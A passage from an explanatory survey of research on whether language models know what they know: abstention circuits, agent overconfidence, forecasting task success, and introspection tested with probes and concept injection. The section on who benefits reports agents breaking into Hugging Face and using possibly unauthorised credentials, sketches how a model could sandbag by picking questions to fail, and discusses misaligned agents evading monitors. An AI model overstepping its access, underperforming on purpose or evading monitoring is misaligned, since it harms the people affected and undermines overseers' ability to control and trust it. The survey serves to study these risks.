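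### An early push to answer and a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first word. They calculated a margin by taking the highest score for a word that would begin an answer and subtracting the highest score for one that would begin something like "I don't know". The sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in nearly 98% of cases. The margin also separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive, indicating an answer, for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

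To find which parts of the network were responsible, they attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each of the larger processing blocks between them, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates to open and, separately, to close. The parts whose gates resisted made up about 5% of the network in a typical model. Those that promoted answering were more common in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining mostly acted near the end, often too weakly to reverse the push toward answering that had already built up.

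Strengthening the answering parts tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining parts were strengthened a thousandfold. This is consistent with abstention being a weak correction that arrives late. Unexpectedly, removing the answering parts also made the models answer more often. Those parts evidently help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions as well as pushing towards an answer, so the decision doesn't depend only on the relative strength of the answering and abstaining parts.

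Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier to read the circuit and decide whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69% to 81%, and unnecessary abstentions fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. Part of this gain probably comes from reading internal activity in general, since an existing detector that wasn't limited to the circuit had an average AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for the new classifier. The circuit also concerns only questions that have no answer or lack the information needed to answer them, so it may not explain why a model gives a wrong birthday for a real person.

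A model's internal representations of different reasons for declining to answer may overlap. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, worked mainly with Qwen3-4B and built pairs of questions that differed only in whether there was a reason to decline. One pair asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies which film. Others replaced a real novel with an invented one, or a harmless task with a harmful one. They computed separate directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm from the average difference in the model's activity between paired questions. Adding a direction to the middle layers also increased abstention for the other two reasons and made the model decline questions it had no reason to decline.

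This overlap might help explain why models confuse flawed questions with gaps in their own knowledge, but it may only reflect the model preparing to refuse, since refusals sound similar whatever the reason. Still, because of the overlap, training a model to say "I don't know" more often might also make it refuse more harmless requests.

### Teaching a model to abstain

The easiest approach is to change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. They also asked for a confidence estimate and added five principles about honesty and evidence. When a model abstained, they then made it guess, to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts.

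| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| "Say you don't know if you're uncertain" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |

Simply inviting GPT-5 mini to admit uncertainty reduced its errors the most, but also lost over half of its right answers. Given the same invitation, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM made GPT-5 mini's error rate much lower while losing about a fifth of its right answers. Discarding answers whose stated confidence fell below a cut-off worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better on average across the three models in the study.

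With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt made GPT-5 mini much more cautious, but it was still right on only 64.5% of the questions it chose to answer. It averaged about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by never answering.

Terven and colleagues compared two kinds of training on Qwen3-14B. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for right answers and penalised it for errors, with different penalties for different confidence thresholds. The gains were inconclusive, though each run used only 504 questions. In the second, they left the model unchanged and trained a separate copy to judge its answers, using 8,000 answers already marked right or wrong. The system released an answer only if this copy was confident enough in it.

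On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, 30.9% of questions were answered with the selector, compared with 20.2% with a filter based on the original model's own P(True). With the selector, 14.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% with the filter. Out of 1,000 questions, that is about 264 right answers instead of 156, with about 45 wrong answers in either case.

Models may not need checked answers to learn when to abstain. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) fine-tuned six open models of up to 8 billion parameters to abstain where their own token probabilities had been low. The study detected no difference between this and training on answers that someone had checked. The result covers short factual questions in English, and the method can't correct errors that a model was confident about to begin with.

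### Does the skill carry over to new subjects?

The gains from training carry over in part to new data. Nguyen and colleagues applied their classifier to two new datasets, including SelfAware, and correct decisions rose by 6.9 points on average, a little over half of the gain on the original datasets. Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach two small Qwen3 models to recognise flawed maths problems and their own failures in maths. They report that the models also improved on knowledge questions, without becoming less accurate.

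Terven and colleagues had less success with a much smaller change. They applied the selector they had trained on TriviaQA, without adjustment, to NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions. It still beat the filter based on P(True), but it scored worse than a system that never answers, so for at least one of the thresholds, too many of the answers it released were wrong.

P(IK) had a similar weakness in 2022. On new subjects, its scores still separated easier questions from harder ones, but the probabilities were wrong. When the subject changes, a model's ranking of its answers seems to hold up better than its calibration. Developers can recalibrate a model's confidence for a new subject, as Terven and colleagues did for TriviaQA with 500 questions, but this requires questions whose answers somebody can check.

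## Do language models know which tasks they can complete?

A model can check an answer it has already written for mistakes, but it has no work to check when it predicts, before starting a task, whether it will succeed. If an assistant is about to rebook a flight, its success depends on web pages it hasn't seen, on steps it hasn't planned and partly on chance, since a model can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A prediction is also most useful before the work starts, because a user would want to know that the assistant is likely to fail before it cancels the old ticket.

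It is hard to measure a model's confidence before it attempts a task. A reasoning model asked to forecast its success on a short task can solve the task in its hidden reasoning first, and then it is rating finished work. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off for short tasks and tested reasoning models only on long tasks that need many actions.

### Forecasts for 1,140 coding problems

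Their first experiment used the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The researchers prompted each model to estimate its chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, and warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". They had each model attempt the problems separately.

All the models were overconfident despite the warning, but most ranked the problems better than chance. More capable models weren't reliably less overconfident or better at ranking. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and ranking, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve too, although most still ranked problems less well than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

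### Nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues penalized overconfidence. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench problem. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and the model could decline any contract. Earlier contracts stayed in the prompt along with the model's programs and their results, so the model could learn from them. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable problems.

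Half of the problems were solvable, so a model's average profit per contract was

½ × (share of solvable problems accepted − share of unsolvable problems accepted).

A model that accepts every contract gains $1 half the time and loses $1 the other half, so it earns nothing on average. Declining every contract or deciding by coin toss also earns nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract, because it would gain $1 on each solvable problem and decline the rest.

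GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model remained somewhat overconfident. Even after repeated failures, the models' average forecasts stayed above 50%.

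Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective without getting better at ranking problems. Being more selective can be enough to earn more, as with the two imaginary models that ranked twenty tasks identically but made $8 and $4.

Learning was probably easier here than in real work, partly because the prompt told models to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. The solvable problems also came from a set of 271 that every model in the original line-up had solved, and the unsolvable ones from a set of 193 that every model had failed. As with P(IK), a model could therefore do well just by recognising what is hard for models in general.

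### Were the estimates or the decisions at fault?

A model could lose money because its estimates are too high or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's contracts by how much profit the model had made so far. In each group, they looked for a threshold estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds accounted for nearly all of every model's decisions.

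They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold probability p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is the value of having made w dollars. Suppose a model that has made nothing so far needs a 70% chance of success to accept. If gaining a dollar is worth 1 to it, losing a dollar must be worth −0.7/0.3, or about −2.3. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues think this is why a small drop in a model's confidence could produce a large drop in the number of contracts it accepted.

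They also count the rise of u with w in every model as a sign of rationality. But the equation guarantees this for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, so the only evidence is how closely the models kept to their thresholds. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model gave its forecast and decision in the same short reply, and a model that accepts nearly everything will fit a low threshold anyway. Still, the conclusion that the estimates were at fault seems right for this experiment. Risk-averse models have thresholds above 50%, so with calibrated forecasts every contract they accepted would have had a positive expected profit.

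Agents that recognise partway through a task that it can't be completed don't always act on this. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 a set of impossible computer tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but responded correctly in only 26. A correct response meant abandoning the task for the right reason without making up a result. Some of this gap may come from the strict scoring, which required a particular procedure for giving up.

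Chen and colleagues then used an automated search to find better prompts and control software for the model. When they rewarded it only for correctly abandoning tasks, the score on the tasks used in the search rose from 45% to 94%. In a similar experiment with customer-service tasks, the version chosen by the search did no better on new impossible tasks, and it completed only 9 of 32 new feasible ones, down from 19 before the search.

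### Confidence while the work goes on

Barkan and colleagues expected forecasts to improve as a model learned more about a task. Their third experiment used 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after each call. The researchers told the models in the prompt that they would be judged on the accuracy of these forecasts, not on whether they solved the problem.

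All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. But it also rose gradually on problems they went on to fail, and their AUROC eventually fell below its starting level. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the finished work. The models that reasoned before acting were no better at predicting their own success than the others.

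Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one agent estimate another's chances of solving each of 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. Both agents were built on the same model. The estimates fell as the work progressed, and the table shows their averages at different stages.

| Model | Problems solved | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished code |
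|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The second agent's prompt asked it to look for signs of confusion, which may explain why confidence fell here but rose in most of Barkan and colleagues' Claude runs. The drop was almost useless as a warning of failure, because confidence fell about as much on problems the first agent solved as on those it failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 was even underconfident.

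The models' confidence rose sharply once they had finished code to review. On one problem in a web browser project, a model first put its chance of success at 45%, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, forecasts made before the work began ranked the problems slightly better than reviews of the finished code did (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, against 0.51 to 0.58), although with only 100 problems these differences could be due to chance.

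Asking the reviewer to find bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for working and broken patches by about the same amount, so a developer could have got a similar result by lowering all the estimates afterwards. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on broken patches than on working ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

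On some other tasks, finished work is much more useful for judging whether the model succeeded. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, and asked them for a confidence score at every step. The final score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60.

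An agent's early confidence can be a poor guide to whether it will succeed, partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who had become an ambassador first searched for ambassadors, then switched to Nobel laureates and their schools, and found him only after combining the two. Its early confidence was about searches it later dropped. On the hardest set of English questions, 87% of runs included at least one such switch. Li and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than stopping it partway.

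The difference between research and coding may arise because research answers are easier to check. An agent looking for the headmaster can check whether a candidate fits all the clues, but a patch that looks correct can still fail a test the agent never saw.

### Has overconfidence shrunk?

Barkan and colleagues tested only coding, with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and had no human results for comparison. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts by models of about the same age could still be far off. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast before starting work was a 99% chance of success, but it solved 22% of the problems.

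In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) applied the same kind of forecast to command-line tasks such as configuring systems and repairing software. They ran each model 32 times per task to compare each forecast with a success rate instead of a single result. On the easier of their two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, both small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder set, the three models overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points.

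Much of GLM-5.2's advantage in judging itself on the easier set came from solving more tasks. It succeeded on about 73% of attempts, so even a forecast of 100% every time would have been only about 27 points too high. Adding each model's overestimate to its success rate gives average forecasts of about 86% for GLM-5.2, 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for Qwen3.5-9B. These forecasts were fairly similar, although the success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

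A recent language model can greatly overestimate its chances of solving problems that are hard even for experts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13 that were unclear, flawed or already settled, leaving 87. The model's forecasts averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it produced nine.

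The model was much better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to solve them (AUROC 0.71) than at estimating the probabilities themselves. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking is useful to a mathematician deciding where to start, but the AUROC is based on only nine successes, some of them on linked problems solved by the same argument. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model was often highly confident because it had mistaken a plausible first step for most of a proof.

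The 51-point gap probably exaggerates how overconfident the model is about mathematics in general. If a model's estimates are noisy and it keeps only the problems with the highest estimates, it will mostly keep problems whose estimates are too high. But an agent that chooses its own work would have the same problem, so the experiment is a reason for caution about that use.

None of these later studies repeated Barkan and colleagues' tasks under the same conditions, so they can't show whether overconfidence has shrunk. They do show that some capable models from 2026 are still very overconfident, at least on tasks they often fail.

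Training can reduce the gap between an agent's confidence and its success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to predict at each step whether it would eventually complete its task. The reward for each forecast was 1 minus its squared error, the same error that the Brier score averages, so calibrated forecasts get the highest average reward. If the true chance of success is 30%, a forecast of 30% gets an average reward of 0.79, and a forecast of 80% gets 0.54. In a text simulation of household tasks, the average gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed no fewer tasks.

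The trained agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which it would need to do to notice that it was going wrong. Hathidara's simulations are also far simpler than commercial software work, and it isn't clear how well the skill would transfer.

### Which requirements can a program check?

To judge its chances of completing a task, an agent also needs to know what would count as success. A program can check that a flight lands before six on Friday, but somebody has to decide what "in good time for dinner" means before a program can check that. An agent that confuses these two kinds of requirement could pass an automatic check and wrongly conclude that it had done what its user wanted.

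Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can tell requirements that a fixed procedure can check from those that need judgement. Four models, including Claude Opus and GPT-4o, labelled 832 requirements. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On the 231 requirements taken from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o labelled 41 of these as checkable, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 145.

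No model was consistently more cautious than the others. On rules written for an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o labelled 71% of the requirements that needed judgement as checkable, more than any of the other three models. One rule forbade the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. A program that read the record's consent field could only confirm what the agent had entered there, so the rule is harder to check than it looks.

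More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on the regulations, but the answers they agreed on were often wrong. On the 71 requirements where the instructions produced agreement, the models were right 58% of the time, whereas calling every requirement checkable would have been right 75% of the time. Rhodes's reference labels for the regulations came from a language model, though a smaller comparison with human labels also found only modest agreement. The credit rules came from a single system. The experiment measures how well models classify rules, which is only one part of knowing whether they can complete a task.

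### Who benefits from better self-assessment?

Poor self-assessment causes problems when an agent acts on it. A company that automatically accepted code whenever the reviewing agent was confident would accept many broken patches. Agents may also persist with tasks they can't complete. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of a 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks as one of the patterns that contributed to the incident. It also reported that an agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

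But an agent that knows its limits is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. A failed step in a cyberattack can alert the defenders, so an agent that attempts only the steps it can complete is harder to catch. The same applies to a misaligned agent deciding whether to evade its monitors. Barkan and colleagues suggest that overconfidence currently limits these risks.

Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about sandbagging, which is deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. Suppose a model tries to get exactly 50 of 100 questions right, perhaps to look too weak to be dangerous. It picks 50 that it is sure it can answer and gets the rest wrong on purpose. If it is right on only 70% of those 50, it scores 35. They expect such shortfalls to be large enough to detect. An evaluator would still need other evidence of the model's ability, because a model doing its best could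 also score 35.

The protection that models' overconfidence provides could easily be lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more selective after a few failures, without any training, and Hathidara's method greatly improved the calibration of a small model. An attacker who can choose among many targets may not need calibration, because a decent ranking is enough to find the easiest one. Developers also have good commercial reasons to make agents better at judging their chances of success, and they can't easily limit that improvement to agents with good aims.

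This is a reason to measure self-assessment on dangerous tasks as well as useful ones, but not a good reason to keep models overconfident, since an overconfident agent may also attempt harmful actions that a better-informed one would avoid as too risky. Barkan and colleagues propose measuring self-assessment in control evaluations, in which a model tries to get harmful code past a monitor, to see how well it can pick out the attempts that would succeed.

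## Do models' reports about themselves draw on their own internal states?

Suppose the booking assistant buys a direct flight, and the woman asks why it didn't pick the cheaper one with a change in Madrid. It answers that it weighed the lower price against her dislike of changing planes. That may well be true, but anyone who had read the conversation could have guessed it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model drew on its internal states.

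Introspection means reporting on an internal state by drawing on that state. The usual test is privileged access, meaning access to information that a reader of the same conversation lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. People know directly when they are hungry, but others have to infer it from their faces or what they say.

### Right for the wrong reason

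Sampling temperature controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature, which looks like introspection. In a follow-up described by Aoki and colleagues, Song and colleagues varied the kind of sentence they asked for. The model generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A second model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well, so the first model was apparently judging its own text as any reader would.

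Song and colleagues also tested what models can report about their knowledge of language. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), similarity between models largely explained any advantage a model had in reporting on itself. Two models trained on very similar text tend to agree about grammar, so one can describe the other's judgements nearly as well as its own.

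A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. The model says this because it learned to in training, and it could do so without any access to its own architecture.

### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

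In a fairer comparison, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of evidence. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it had information the second lacked. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues note in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that this advantage mostly appears in simple settings and doesn't consistently carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

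The result may also have a modest explanation, which is that the model runs much of the computation it would use to make the choice. A person does something similar when she imagines being offered an aisle seat to see whether she would take it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that such a simulation would be privileged access, but they reserve "introspection" for something stronger, in which one internal representation is about another (for instance, one that means "that answer was a guess"). The distinction matters for theories of the mind, but less to someone who wants to know whether the assistant would buy the next fare up without asking, since a simulated answer would be just as useful to her.

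Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. Later work by Bozoukov and colleagues, cited in Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can capture this ability. This leaves open the possibility that a general push towards risk changes both the gambles a model takes and how it describes itself, without the model examining how it chooses.

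Atkinson and colleagues extended an experiment by Plunkett and others that uses habits no one could guess from common sense. They gave each of 100 fictional characters random weights, from −100 to 100, on five attributes of some product, and trained a model to choose as each character would. An option's score is the sum of

weight × (position on the attribute's scale, from 0 to 1).

Suppose a character gives noise a weight of −100, room size a weight of 50 and everything else a weight of zero. A hotel rated 0.8 for noise and 0.6 for size scores −80 + 30 = −50. A quieter, smaller hotel rated 0.3 for noise and 0.2 for size scores −30 + 10 = −20, so the character would choose the second hotel.

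The training data contained choices but no weights. The model then had to state the weights in a separate conversation, with no record of its choices. After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices implied weights that correlated at 0.82 with the character's, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices implied. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but not to describe how they chose, and two of them stated weights that correlated negatively with those their choices implied.

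Someone with a list of the choices could also have worked out the weights, as the researchers did to score the reports, so the better evidence of introspection comes from inside the network. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that preferences appeared five or six layers earlier in the model that reported them accurately than in the one that didn't, in a network of 64 layers. They suggest that preferences have to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them. A 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't normally describe its preferences did much better when training was limited to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

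They also trained 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported, and measured how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw on the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the two groups' similarities overlap, so a low similarity can't show that a particular model's reports are unreliable. Singh and colleagues also note, about the earlier experiment, that a model might have stored knowledge of its habits without being able to monitor a decision as it happens.

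### Comparing a model's own states with another model's

Both a model and an outsider can try to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. In April 2026, Ashuach and colleagues compared the two using probes. They gave each question to a target model and to several others, recorded the activity in each network at the end of the question, and trained probes to predict whether the target's answer would be right. One probe was trained on the target's own activity, and each of the others on another model's activity. If the target has privileged access, the probe trained on its own activity should predict best.

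On the full sets of questions, a probe of a model's own internal states mostly had no advantage over a probe of another model's. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, whose own-state probe had a small advantage on facts but none on mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed no advantage on either. Gemma's activity was also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its advantage may only mean that it represents questions in more detail.

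Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a difference. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that reads Gemma's activity can learn when Gemma is about to be right, and on four factual questions out of five this also gives the correct prediction for Llama. They therefore kept the probes as they were and scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. (Retraining on those questions would have let the outside probe succeed by predicting the opposite of its own model's result.)

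The table shows the own-state probe's AUROC minus the best outside probe's, averaged over layers, in a version of the experiment that added a larger model.

| Target model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, models disagree | Maths problems, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
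| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

Probes of a model's own states outperform outside probes on factual questions, but not on mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, but this is a share of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score, so the raw gains are smaller. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on trivia is 6.8% of that distance, which means the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same arithmetic, the own-state probes of the three smaller models scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on all three factual datasets. These questions are the hardest to predict because what the models have in common doesn't help, but 0.53 is still barely better than guessing. Using only the most informative layer raised Gemma's gain on trivia to 0.08.

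The difference between subjects makes sense, because whether a model can recall a singer's birthday depends on what was in its training text, which another model can't access. The difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem itself, which every model has access to. The advantage on facts was absent in the first layers and became reliable between about a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's own retrieval of facts.

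Even a model that can inspect its own recall can't always tell whether what it recalls is true. Chi and colleagues, as summarised by Ashuach and colleagues, found that when a model makes an error by retrieving a wrong fact, its internal states look just like those behind a correct answer. A model that had learned the wrong birthday for a singer would recall it in the same way as the right one, so inspecting its internal states wouldn't reveal the mistake. Other errors do seem to be detectable from internal states, since Orgad and colleagues found that a model can represent the right answer internally while writing a wrong one.

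Probes also show only what information researchers can extract from a network. A model may not use that information when it reports its confidence, just as Gemma 2 seemed to make little use of some of its signals for familiar names.

### Putting a concept into the network

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Lindsey did this at Anthropic using a form of steering he calls concept injection. To get a vector for bread, for example, he took a Claude model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after the same request with other words in place of "bread". He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to the activity in one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success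 only if the model claimed to detect something before it mentioned the concept, named the concept correctly, and stayed coherent.

Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the experiment, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing injected. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models mostly did worse. Models with only pretraining gave so many false alarms that they showed no net ability, so post-training seems to matter.

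The injections left Opus 4.1's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions unchanged, so they didn't simply make it more likely to say yes. But it usually missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its output. After an injection of "ocean", one response read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Detection also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had detected the concept.

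In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked about it afterwards. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the vector for bread into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as intended, which was false because Lindsey had chosen it. The text before its answer was the same in both cases, so the model's claim about its intention did depend on an internal state.

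Lindsey found that models can also influence their internal states. When he told a model to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence, its activity moved towards the vector for aquariums. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can do this without being told the target. They had four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters repeat one sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score. The models weren't told that the score came from their internal activity, such as how positively they represented the sentence. No model could reliably raise the score, and the few significant effects were small. This is mildly reassuring for developers who monitor internal activity, since a model that could adjust its own activity at will might use that ability to evade monitoring.

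### Something odd, or something in particular?

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The percentages for detection and naming come from each model's best layer for that measure and leave out incoherent responses.

| Model | Claimed to detect an injection | Named it correctly | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
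| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% |

When nothing was injected, Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50. When a concept was injected, the models mostly guessed common, concrete words unrelated to it. If they could identify the concept, near misses such as "flour" for "bread" should have been common. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection doesn't depend on content, so the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to tell what it is.

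A model could name the injected concept correctly without introspecting, because injecting "bread" makes it more likely to talk about bread. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that it no longer acted directly on the reply, Qwen named the right concept far less often. In another experiment, putting the concept word into the model's side of the conversation beforehand raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4, which again suggests that naming and detection are separate processes. Lindsey's 20% figure required both, so it may understate how often Claude detected an injection and overstate how well it could identify the concept by introspection.

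Some of the detections probably came from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. With injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. At a setting where this happened less, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. But it said yes more often at that setting when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of the detection is genuine.

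Singh and colleagues questioned what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did reasonably well on the original task, but they also reported injected thoughts on many of the obsession trials. When the researchers let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Both models seem to have been responding to something unusual, whether in the prompt or from an injection.

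Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the test of privileged access, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. But they don't count success on it as introspection in their stronger sense, because a simple program could also succeed by printing "my activations were altered" whenever activity passed some threshold. They couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so Opus 4.1 might have done better. A simple detector like this could still be useful, for instance to catch tampering, but the woman couldn't learn from it why the assistant chose her flight.

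Other apparent successes look weaker when the text alone is enough to predict the answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal activity favoured an answer it had learned (the capital of France is Paris) and a false one in the prompt (Rome). They sorted the results into three classes and asked the model to predict the class from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of the learned answer and 54% about the strength of the false one. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier that was given only two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 50% and 55% of the time, respectively. The model's accuracy therefore isn't evidence that its predictions were based on its internal activity.

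### Training a model to read itself

If models introspect poorly, developers could try to train them to do it better. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to read a text and report the activity of a single neuron on a particular word, a number the researchers could measure exactly.

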